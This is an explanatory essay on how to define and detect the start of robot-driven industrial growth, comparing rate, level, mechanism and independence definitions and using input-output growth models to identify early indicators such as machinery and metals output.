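# Defining and detecting the onset of robot-driven industrial growth

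## What is robot-driven industrial growth?

Robot-driven industrial growth is growth in industrial output whose rate depends on machines rather than on the number of human workers, because automated production creates more automated production. No economy has grown this way so far. People still load, adjust, repair and supervise factory machines, so producing more goods requires either more workers or more output per worker. If machines could do nearly all of this work, including making machines, factories could build more factories, which could build others in turn, and growth would compound.

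Several authors call the prospect an "industrial explosion", meaning growth in physical output such as steel, electricity, machines and buildings. The monetary value of output can behave quite differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of farming. People did not want much more food as it became cheaper to produce, so agriculture makes up less than 1% of US GDP despite huge gains in productivity.

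### The feedback loop

People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces today, and most of the rest replaces worn-out machines and buildings, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder says the rate of reinvestment is low because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

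An invented example makes the mechanism visible. Take a region whose machines are worth 100 and turn out goods worth 50 a year. It puts 40% of its output into new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

g = s × a − d

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, a is the output from each unit of machinery, and d is the share that wears out. In the first year that gives 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15%.

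Whether the region keeps growing depends on whether its machines need workers. If they do, and the number of workers stays fixed while owners of machines receive a quarter of all earnings (roughly the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse give for the economy as a whole), then doubling the machines raises output by only 19% in the standard textbook model of growth. Output per machine (a) falls as the stock grows, while replacement costs rise in proportion to the stock. Growth stops once the region has about 6.3 times its original machinery and produces only 59% more than at the start. If the machines need no workers, doubling them doubles output, a stays at 0.5, and the region grows by 15% every year until it runs short of something that machines cannot make or dig up.

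The speed of growth depends heavily on the share of output that goes back into making machines. In a toy example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, but only three-quarters of them work on copies while the rest make other goods, so the stock of factories doubles about every two and a half years. Growth also depends on what the machines cost. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, gets very fast growth from a simple model with no technical progress, and a key quantity in that model is the price of one AI system that can flexibly replace a worker. A robot that could do any factory job but cost many times what it earned in a year would meet the technical condition, but the stock of robots would still grow slowly.

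Some economists doubt that the loop would run freely. Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. The tasks that machines do badly are "weak links" that limit everything else. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Twentyfold growth is also finite, so the two sides disagree only about how high the limit is. Binder's figure also depends on displaced workers being able to do the remaining tasks. The limit matters less than it may seem for dating the start, because a loop that eventually reaches it could still transform industry first.

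### What it is that replicates

In robot-driven industrial growth, the entire chain of mines, smelters, power stations, factories and vehicles has to reproduce itself, with robots as one product among many. A robot contains steel, copper, motors, electronics and plastics. Steel needs ore, coal and electricity, electronics need chip plants, and all of the plants need concrete and construction machinery. Nobody in this literature relies on a single machine that assembles a copy of itself, although the phrase "robots building robots" suggests one. Engineers use *closure* to mean the share of what is needed to make a set of machines that those same machines can provide.

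On this view, robots are a modest part of the problem. In Binder's calculations, which use official US tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, robots and computer chips for automation make up only a small fraction of total output. Robot arms in a plant may assemble more robot arms from delivered parts, but if people still mine the copper and build the power station, the number of people limits production as a whole.

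The system can also include many kinds of machines, not only humanoid robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect humanoid robots to be in high demand at first, because most equipment is designed for human bodies, and specialised machines to be more efficient later. Binder's list includes self-driving excavators, cranes, and robotic arms on factory floors.

### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, divide the process into three stages.

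In the first stage, AI systems design the products, plan the production and direct human workers, who still do the physical work. Output per worker could rise considerably, and the AI systems could use the human workforce to build the first capable robots. But the number of human workers still limits production, so this stage lacks the loop described above, even though its growth may look impressive in the statistics.

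Growth becomes robot-driven in the strict sense in the second stage, when factories become autonomous. Robots replace human manual labor, production from mine to finished machine needs little human work, and the system's output can be used to expand the system.

The third stage is manufacturing at a very small scale, by steering individual reactive molecules into place. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation from January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill call it atomically precise manufacturing and rename the second stage "autonomous replicators". The main reason to think this kind of manufacturing is possible is that living cells do something similar when they turn genetic instructions into proteins, and some organisms double their mass within days. This stage is by far the most speculative of the three, and a date for the start of robot-driven growth does not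 depend on it.

The stages would overlap. A car plant might reach the second stage while the mines that supply it were still in the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a relatively gradual start, since people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

### Stocks, flows and doubling times

Robot statistics include both stocks and flows. A *stock* is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the robots in use on 31 December. A *flow* is an amount per period, such as the robots that factories install during a year. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry association that publishes the standard counts, reports both. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) gives a stock of 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year, and a flow of more than 600,000 installations, up 11%. A 9% rise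 to 5 million is about 400,000 robots, so roughly 200,000 of the new robots offset old ones that dropped out of the count.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year a quantity takes about 23 years to double, which fits Binder's remark that physical output now doubles every few decades. At 9%, the growth of the robot stock in 2025, doubling takes eight years. At 100% it takes one year, about the pace that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. (Some authors quote a continuous rate r instead, for which T = ln 2 / r. A continuous rate of 0.69 is the same as 100% a year.)

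The formula can also be used to calculate a growth rate from a doubling time. The IFR notes that the stock of robots more than doubled in seven years, which requires average growth of at least 10.4% a year. The 9% growth in 2025 was therefore a little slower than the recent average. The stock is growing quickly compared with most industrial equipment, but its growth is not speeding up.

### Some terms from economics

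*Capital goods* are the machines, buildings and equipment that firms use to produce other things. A delivery van is a capital good and a family car is a consumer good, even if the same assembly line made both. Only capital goods are part of the loop, because only they add to the capacity to produce.

The *capital share* is the part of income or value added that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts labour's share in British production and construction at around 50%, which leaves about half for capital. If machines took over the remaining work, capital's share should rise towards 100%, though workers' weak bargaining power or a lack of competition among firms can also raise it.

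Economists sort data series by when they move relative to the change they are used to detect. A *leading* indicator moves before the change. Machine tool orders, for example, should lead output because a firm orders a tool well before the tool produces anything. A *coincident* indicator, such as monthly industrial production, moves with the change, and a *lagging* indicator moves after it. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* simulates a changeover to full automation in which output of machinery and metals surges early and electricity supply follows late.

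### Why the date matters

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that new power stations and advanced factories take one to three years to build, even without permit delays. A government that is late to recognize the start of robot-driven industrial growth will therefore also be late to get the electricity it needs. Governments are already planning for this growth. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 treats robots as main drivers of economic growth, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

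The date of onset also matters for safety policy. A much larger industrial base could produce much larger arsenals. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange with today's stockpiles, but would be much more likely if stockpiles grew by orders of magnitude. Any treaty or law meant to take effect when robot-driven industrial growth begins needs an agreed way to detect its onset.

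Fast growth could also shift the balance of power between states. If two countries follow the same growth path and one is L years ahead, its output is larger by a factor of 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time in years. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, the figure Binder gives. At 9% growth a year, the same lead means only 19% more. A short delay could therefore matter much more when growth is fast, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states would have an advantage because they can hold down consumption and reinvest more.

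### Why the start is hard to see

Even rapid compound growth in one part of industry adds little to total output while that part is small. Suppose that fully automated production accounts for 0.1% of industrial output and doubles every year, while the rest of industry grows by 3% a year. The pattern hardly depends on these invented figures.

| Year | Automated share of output at year's end | Growth of total output during the year |
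|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 43% | 30% |

The loop runs at full speed from the first day, but after five years total output shows only the growth of a good year for industry. Anyone watching only total output would probably not suspect anything until around year seven. By then the automated part would have doubled about six times, which would be visible if it were measured separately. However, official statistics might well not record it separately when it is only 0.1% of output.

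Robot-driven industrial growth could also be mistaken for an ordinary boom. Binder expects its early phase to resemble an investment boom, in which investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods rise, and idle factories reopen. He thinks it plausible that factories would employ more people for a time. An analyst waiting for cheap goods and factories without workers could therefore miss the early phase.

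The surge in robot sales that took installations to a record in 2022 might have misled an observer. The Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports, from IFR data, that factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024, more than double the number a decade earlier but 2% below the record. The stock of robots still grew by 9% that year because it counts every robot in service, so anyone following the stock alone would have missed the stall in installations.

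## What should count as the start?

Writers on robot-driven industrial growth have defined its start in four ways, usually without comparing them. A *rate* definition sets a speed, such as output growing by 30% a year. A *level* definition sets an amount of automation, such as machines doing 90% of the tasks in manufacturing. A *mechanism* definition requires that machines make more machines with almost no human work. An *independence* definition requires that industry could carry on if all the people disappeared.

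A useful definition refers to something people can observe early enough to act. It should exclude growth that lacks the feedback loop and include every case where the loop is already running. None of the four definitions meets all of these requirements.

| Definition | Observable? | Possible without the loop? | Can the loop begin without it? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (total output) | Yes, with some delay | Yes | Yes, for years | Often not |
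| Level | Partly | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Mechanism | Only by tracing supply chains | No, though the loop may be too weak to produce growth | No | Yes |
| Independence | No | Yes, if nobody uses the capacity to grow | Yes | No |

### Rates

The best-known threshold is growth of 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces. Davidson (2021) called this explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* It is about ten times the present pace, and at that rate GWP would double every 2.6 years. Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, used a similar figure in a draft report that defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth of about 20–30% a year.

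Tenfold increases in the growth rate have happened before. In the long-run estimates Davidson cites, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He chose his threshold to ask whether growth could become that fast by 2100, and it works better for that question than for dating the start of faster growth.

GWP measures value, so physical output could double every year while GWP grew by much less than 30%. Binder does not convert his growth rates into GDP, because full automation would disrupt the prices the conversion depends on.

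A threshold for physical industrial output would give different dates depending on how much weight each industry had, because output would double at different times in different industries. In the model in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, machinery and metals double within months of full automation, but electricity and other utilities take about four years if equipment runs for the same hours as today.

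Total output is also slow to show the change. The same work includes a simpler calculation in which investors divert part of GDP each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after about five years if they divert 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and after about twelve years if they divert 0.1%.

Counting robots instead of output would give an earlier start date, but ordinary growth could then be mistaken for robot-driven growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) measures the speed of its autonomous stage by the time robots take to double in number, and puts the most recent doubling at six years. It also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, though none of those products built the factories that made them. Robots could also multiply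 that quickly without building their own factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that outside investors would put a lot of money into a very profitable robot industry, so the number of robots could grow faster than robots earned back their cost.

Small starting numbers make this worse. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that extending current production trends would give about 75 million humanoid robots by 2031, but calls their present growth "probably anomalous".

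### Levels

Several arguments about automation depend on the level of automation, though none was offered as a definition of the start. Binder, for example, claims that production could grow twentyfold if people still did one task in twenty. By the same reasoning, it could grow a hundredfold with 99% of tasks automated. If output doubled every year, industry would reach these limits after 4.3 and 6.6 years. A high level of automation therefore allows more growth but does not cause it. Owners might consume the extra output, or the factories might still depend on mines and building sites that need many workers.

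The level also depends on how one defines a task and which industries one includes. A plant can be almost fully automated while its suppliers still do nearly all their work by hand.

The loop could begin while average automation is still low, because only the industries that make capital goods need to be automated. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes a special case where machines multiply without human workers, but making consumer goods still requires people. Workers keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods. If capital's share of that income is a third, consumption grows only a third as fast as the stock of machines. The paper sets this case aside because it needs an exact assumption about how capital and labour combine, and in its main models the labour share falls towards zero. Even so, the case shows that the loop can start without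 a high economy-wide level of automation or a collapsing labour share.

### Mechanism

Most of the theory is based on the mechanism. Trammell and Korinek's basic condition is that machines become close enough substitutes for workers that capital can drive growth by itself. The earlier formula, g = s × a − d, then gives the growth rate, where a is now literally the number of machines a machine can build per year.

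Their model even gives an exact starting point, for an economy in which robots can do all human work. Firms begin to build robots once

K / L > (1/θ) × α / (1 − α)

where K/L is capital per worker, 1/θ is the cost of a robot that replaces one worker, and α is the share of output that pays for equipment. With α at one third, capital per worker has to exceed half the price of the robot. US fixed assets of roughly $50 trillion come to around $300,000 per worker, while Forethought puts the present cost of a humanoid at $30,000–150,000. On these figures the economic condition already holds, and what is missing is a robot that can do the work.

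The robots also have to last. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If robots wore out that quickly, d in the formula would be so large that the stock of robots could shrink even if robots made every replacement.

This kind of definition excludes booms that depend on people, and it can apply while the automated part of industry is still tiny. But it is hard to check whether the definition is met, because measuring how much human work goes into a machine requires tracing the machine back through all its suppliers. The definition also needs a numerical threshold for "almost no human work."

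### Independence

Cotra proposed the strictest test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Under this test, AI systems are self-sufficient if they, together with their chips, robots and power stations, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. The test is formally about AI, but in practice it covers much of heavy industry, because making chips requires mines, electricity and transport.

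In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95–99% of a job and a person to do the rest, and he expects firms to expand production on that basis. The remaining tasks are scattered, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. This is a good objection to Binder's twentyfold figure, which assumes that freed workers can go where they are needed. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks, much as language models learned many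 kinds of writing at once.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that firms have strong reasons to train AI on such work, and that a capable enough system could learn by trial and error.

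Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are replaceable. No one can run the experiment that would settle the question. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale based on how much output an industry would lose without people. In every major sector today, the loss would be 100%. At "adequacy", machines could barely produce anything without people. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. The scale is clearer than the original test, but people would probably not notice adequacy in AI research, since nobody would hand the work over to systems that could barely do it.

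Even if people could observe independence, it would come too late to mark the start. Cotra calls it "a pretty late milestone", and Lee's partly human system could expand for years without becoming independent. Cotra also suggests a more practical measure, the number of people that AI systems still need, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

The conversation also shows why an agreed definition matters. Cotra asks whether a clear run of yearly doublings in humanoid production would justify extrapolation. She observes that she and Lee cannot agree that a trend has started because they disagree about whether existing humanoids count.

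### A tenfold boom that stops

The most important false start is the stage in which AI systems direct human workers. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. AI coaching through cameras and earpieces might double output per worker. Better management might triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Moving office workers into manual jobs could double the workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

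A tenfold gain spread evenly over five years is growth of 10^(1/5) − 1, or 58% a year, so output would double every eighteen months without any machine replication. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* computes the von Neumann growth rate of a fully automated US economy, the fastest it could sustain if it reinvested everything. With equipment running today's hours, that rate is equivalent to about 75% a year. Someone looking only at total output could easily confuse the two kinds of growth. The tenfold gain would have to take almost nine years for its average growth to fall below 30% a year.

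Ten is probably a high estimate. Some firms are productive partly because they employ better workers, so the factors may overlap, and Forethought presents the essay as a rough research note. Workers also need machines. If the whole gain acted like a tenfold increase in the workforce, with the stock of machines unchanged and capital receiving a quarter of income, output would rise 5.6-fold in the textbook model. Over five years, that is still growth of 41% a year.

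This stage could reasonably count as the start. Ten times as much steel, electricity and weaponry would matter to governments whatever had produced it. There may also be no visible boundary between this boom and the building of autonomous factories, and anyone who waits for those factories loses warning time.

The case against counting the boom as the start is stronger when the goal is to date the onset. The boom's growth stops once every available worker is working as efficiently as possible. A forecaster who mistook the boom for the loop and extrapolated 58% annual growth for ten years would expect output to rise a hundredfold, which would be ten times too high if growth stopped after five years. The boom also doesn't guarantee that capable robots will follow soon. It is better to treat it as a possible precursor and date it separately. Employment would help distinguish the boom from the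 loop, since the boom draws more people into manual work and the loop can continue when no more are available.

### One path, four dates

In this hypothetical example, industrial output grows by 3% a year until year 10, when a fully automated chain of production appears. Its output starts at 2% of the industrial total and doubles every year, while the rest of industry keeps growing by 3%.

| Year | Event | Definition satisfied |
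|---|---|---|
| 7 | Machines do 90% of tasks inside factories, but people still mine, build and repair | Level |
| 10 | One chain, from mine to finished machine, needs almost no human work | Mechanism |
| 15 | Total industrial output grows by more than 30% in a year | Rate |
| 20 | The last jobs that only people could do disappear | Independence |

The dates in years 7, 10 and 20 are assumptions. The date in year 15 is calculated from total output, which grows by 25% in year 14 and 38% in year 15. By the start of year 20, industry produces about 22 times as much as it did when the chain appeared, so a government that waited for independence would have missed nearly everything it wanted to prepare for.

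The definitions could easily give dates in a different order. If investors had doubled the number of robots between years 1 and 3, a rate definition based on robots would have put the start in year 3, twelve years before one based on output. A boom in AI-directed labour before year 7 would have made the output rate definition give the earliest date, even though robots weren't driving the growth.

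### A working definition

The mechanism is the best guide to when the loop begins, but a claim that it exists needs confirmation from growth. From here on, *onset* means the earliest date from which both of these hold:

- A connected chain of industries, from raw materials to finished machines, adds to its own capacity with at most one twentieth of the human work per unit of output that such production needs today, suppliers included.
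- The chain's physical output then grows by at least 30% a year for three years in a row, mostly by means of machines that the chain itself has made.

The numbers are conventions, and forecasting questions will need more precise wording. The one-twentieth figure allows more than four doublings before the chain needs more workers than there are in today's workforce, provided that workers can move. If Lee is right that they often cannot, growth will stall and the second condition will fail. Requiring the chain to make most of its own machines excludes a boom that relies on equipment bought from outside.

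The threshold of 30% annual growth is deliberately lower than Binder's estimates. Even if robots and computing were ten times as expensive, he estimates that a fully automated economy that reinvests everything would double in just over two years, compared with 2.6 years at 30%. A loop whose owners consumed most of its output could still grow more slowly than the threshold, and the definition would exclude it. Three years of 30% growth multiplies output by 2.2, so the chain's output has to more than double before anyone can confirm the start date.

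On the invented path, onset comes at the start of year 10. An observer with separate figures for the automated chain could confirm it at the end of year 12, when total industrial output is growing by only about 10% a year.

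## What would change first if it began?

At onset, the automated chain would be a tiny part of industry, so an observer needs to know which statistics would change before the totals do. Growth models help identify these statistics, because a chain that builds itself needs a very different mix of goods from what industry produces today. The models also estimate how fast the chain could grow, and so how soon the new mix would become visible.

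### Two rough estimates of speed

Forethought estimates how quickly machines could double in number with today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies. Its first method uses national statistics. In 2022, US manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that added value had been new buildings and equipment, they would have produced as much as they already owned in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years.

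The note has "billions" where it should have "trillions", and its summary table inverts both ratios, dividing yearly output by the cost of the capital. The worked examples in the text use the correct ratios, so these errors don't affect the conclusions.

The figure of 2.1 years leaves out compounding. New factories would start producing before the stock had doubled, and their output would go into building more. With continuous reinvestment, the stock grows at a rate of 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.48 = 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock wore out each year, the rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

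The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot takes to earn back its cost. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because AI would direct it with the skill of the best workers, which gives $240,000 a year. At that rate, a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months.

Five months is much too short for a doubling time, as the note explains. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, owners would have to recover the cost of new factories in about one year, and the charge would be ten times as high. Building the factories quickly would also cost more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years.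 Forethought then lowers it to about a year because AI would take over the paid design and office work behind each robot. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

Both methods treat industry as if it made one product that could serve any purpose. A real factory needs particular amounts of steel, concrete, machinery and electricity, and the industry that supplies one of them may be far too small. A model has to represent each industry separately to show which ones would have to grow most.

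### An economy with two industries

In an invented example of such a model, one industry makes machines and the other generates electricity. For each $1 of machines it makes a year, the machine industry needs $1 worth of installed machines and uses $0.10 of electricity. For each $1 of electricity it generates a year, the electricity industry needs $4 worth of installed machines. Machines wear out at 5% a year, and neither industry needs workers.

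Each dollar of yearly machine output therefore requires $1.40 of equipment, with $1 in the workshops and $0.40 in the power stations. If all new machines go back into the two industries, a year's output adds 1 / 1.40, or 71%, to the equipment that produced it. Subtracting 5% for wear leaves growth of 66% a year, which is the economy's von Neumann growth rate. No other mix of workshops and power stations could sustain faster growth, since extra power stations would have no customers and too few would leave machines idle. At this rate, the economy produces ten times as much machinery as electricity.

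Suppose it starts far from that mix. It makes $10 of machines and $30 of electricity a year, because households buy $29 of electricity and keep buying it. Of the $10 of machines, $6.50 replaces worn-out equipment and $3.50 goes into expansion.

| | Machines | Electricity | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| After 1 year | 12.5 | 30.3 | 42.8 |
| After 3 years | 23.6 | 31.4 | 54.9 |
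| After 5 years | 54.3 | 34.4 | 88.7 |
| After 9 years | 375 | 66 | 441 |

Machine output doubles in the third year, total output in the fifth and electricity in the ninth. In the first year, machine output grows by 25% and electricity by less than 1%, even though the loop is already running.

### The same calculation for the United States

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 US industries, using official input-output tables for 2017. The calculation starts from an identity called the material balance. Whatever an industry makes in a year must go to other firms as materials, replace worn-out equipment, become additional equipment, or go to households and foreign buyers. If households and foreign buyers take nothing, and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

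x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. A records the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, such as the dollars of steel in a dollar of cars. D records what it needs to replace worn-out equipment. B records the capital requirements, meaning the stock of buildings and equipment behind each dollar of yearly output. In the invented economy, A holds the $0.10 of electricity, and B holds the $1 and the $4.

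A computer then looks for a growth rate and a list of outputs that satisfy all 398 lines at once. Only one rate allows a balanced solution in which every industry's output is positive. That rate is the fastest growth the industries can sustain together, and the list shows how large each industry has to be.

Replacing the workers requires two more industries. One makes robot bodies, each of which costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres, where $425,000 of equipment and buildings replaces about 130 people. Binder assumes robot makers buy much the same inputs as makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment.

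If equipment runs for the same hours as now, the resulting continuous growth rate is 0.56 a year, equivalent to the 75% a year mentioned earlier, and output doubles in 1.2 years. If labour were free, the rate would be 0.61, so the need for robots and computing slows growth only a little. A version with coarser data and free labour gives continuous rates between 0.39 in Germany and 0.68 in France, so the United States is not a special case. Binder sets aside the figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.

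The rate falls as the model becomes more realistic. The right-hand column assumes that plants run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, except during maintenance.

| Included in the model | Growth rate and doubling time, today's hours | Growth rate and doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
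| Also construction lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| Also household consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The second row doubles the equipment that mines and wells need, to allow for poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels. Metals matter little, but oil is the main difficulty because building enough new capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil reserves.

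Construction lags matter more when growth is fast. Steel that goes into a factory produces nothing until the factory opens, and by then an economy without lags would have grown considerably. In a one-industry economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 0.79 per year, a half-year lag lowers the rate to about 0.59, which solves g = 0.79 × e^(−0.5g). The model uses average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Six months may be too short for today's builders, who take one to two years to finish most factories, but the materials arrive gradually and wait on average for about half the construction time.

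Consumption makes the largest difference. Growth falls by almost half in the last row, which uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save. With today's working hours, the rate of 0.23 means growth of 26% a year, so a fully automated chain whose owners consumed that much would narrowly miss the 30% threshold in the definition of onset.

The 1.2-year figure is thus an upper limit on speed under particular assumptions. The method has a good record in ordinary conditions. Binder notes that in 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, projected US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That projection covered one industry in an economy that still employed people, so it supports the method's accounting more than the forecast of rapid growth.

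### Which industries would have to grow

The list of outputs is more useful to an observer than the growth rate because it shows how an economy growing at the maximum rate would differ from the present one. These shares come from the version that includes robots and computing but not the later corrections.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
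| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% |

Machinery's share rises about sixteenfold and primary metals' share elevenfold. The direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact figures, because the shares are calculated at today's prices, which would change a great deal. Robots make up only 1.4% of output even when they do all the physical work, so tracking only robot makers would capture a very small part of the change.

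### From today's mix to the new one

Binder uses a second model to study how today's economy could reach this mix. It groups US output into 71 industries and assumes that machines can do every job from the first day. A planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much to add. Household consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today.

Machinery and primary metals would change first, doubling within months, as described earlier. Construction would come next, and utilities, mainly electricity, would take years to double.

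| Years until utilities reach | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery output can double quickly because the country makes so little machinery compared with what fast growth needs. Diverting a modest amount of steel, electronics and construction from other uses is enough to double an industry that accounts for 1% of output. Electricity is harder to expand quickly because the industry is already large, and households and firms use nearly all the power it produces. It also needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output, and other industries have to make that equipment first.

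Consumption and investment lags delay growth in electricity further. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, utilities double after 4.3 years, even with plants running day and night. Most plausible combinations of savings rate and lag give four to five years, but a savings rate of 30% and a lag of one year give 6.7 years.

The second doubling is much faster than the first. With half of output saved and a half-year lag, it takes 2.3 years, because by then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. In the middle row of the table, electricity output grows by an average of 17% a year up to the first doubling and 44% a year up to the second. Someone who applied a 30% growth threshold to electricity would therefore date the start several years late, even though everything was automated from the beginning.

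The order in which industries expand does not depend much on the final product the planner wants. A planner who wants tanks in ten years and one who wants houses should both begin by building machinery, metalworks and construction capacity, and switch to the final product near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the driver who detours to a motorway because it makes a long trip faster. The early signal is more useful as a result, because an observer can look for it without knowing whether the machines' owners have civilian or military aims. The theorem holds only over a long horizon, so a government that wanted as many shells as possible within a year would start making them right away.

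### The signal from a small start

The transition model unrealistically automates the whole economy at once, but the composition of output should change before the total even if the automated chain starts small. Suppose the chain starts at 0.1% of the whole economy's output and doubles every year, like the automated production in the earlier example. Suppose also that machinery makes up 17.1% of the chain's output, as in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and 1.1% of all other output.

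| Year | Growth of total output | Growth of machinery output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 21% |
| 7 | 7.9% | 47% |

Machinery output grows as fast in year 3 as total output does in year 7. This lead is about four doublings of the chain, because machinery's share of the chain is roughly sixteen times its share of the rest of the economy, and 2^4 = 16. If the chain doubled every two years, the lead would be about eight years. The signal would be even stronger if the chain also bought machinery from ordinary factories at first.

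A single year of 8% growth in machinery would prove very little, because machinery output rises and falls more than total output in ordinary business cycles. Several years of accelerating growth would be much harder to explain that way, particularly if metals and construction followed while electricity lagged. But an ordinary investment boom also starts with machinery, so observers would have to check employment in the same factories, as with the boom in AI-directed labour.

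The first change may also appear abroad. Binder's first model has no foreign trade and the second keeps it at today's level, so all the additional machinery comes from domestic factories. A country that imported its machine tools could begin to build an automated chain while its own machinery output hardly changed. The early increase would appear in the exporters' order books, so world totals would be more reliable than those of any one country.

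### What the models leave out

Binder's transition model describes what happens after onset much better than what leads up to it. It assumes that AI and robots can do every job from the start, though some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. It has no period in which robots work in car plants but fail on building sites, and its planner is certain that the investment will pay off. Real investors might wait, and the first automated construction crews would probably be slow. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, made the related complaint that the analyses show such growth is possible but barely address how likely it is.

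Production methods stay fixed as well. Binder expects growth to be much faster once firms can redesign methods that now suit human workers and human wages. Redesign could also change which industries move first. A building that lasts fifty years is a poor investment if the same materials could help double the economy within two years, so firms would probably choose cheaper equipment and replace it sooner. Construction might then be a weaker signal, and machinery a stronger one, than the table of shares implies.

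The slow growth of electricity is also uncertain, because it depends on power stations being like today's. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes separate work in which Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. If such a system needed much less equipment for each unit of electricity, utilities might keep up with the rest of industry. Machinery and metals would still be worth watching, because the economy makes so little of them now.

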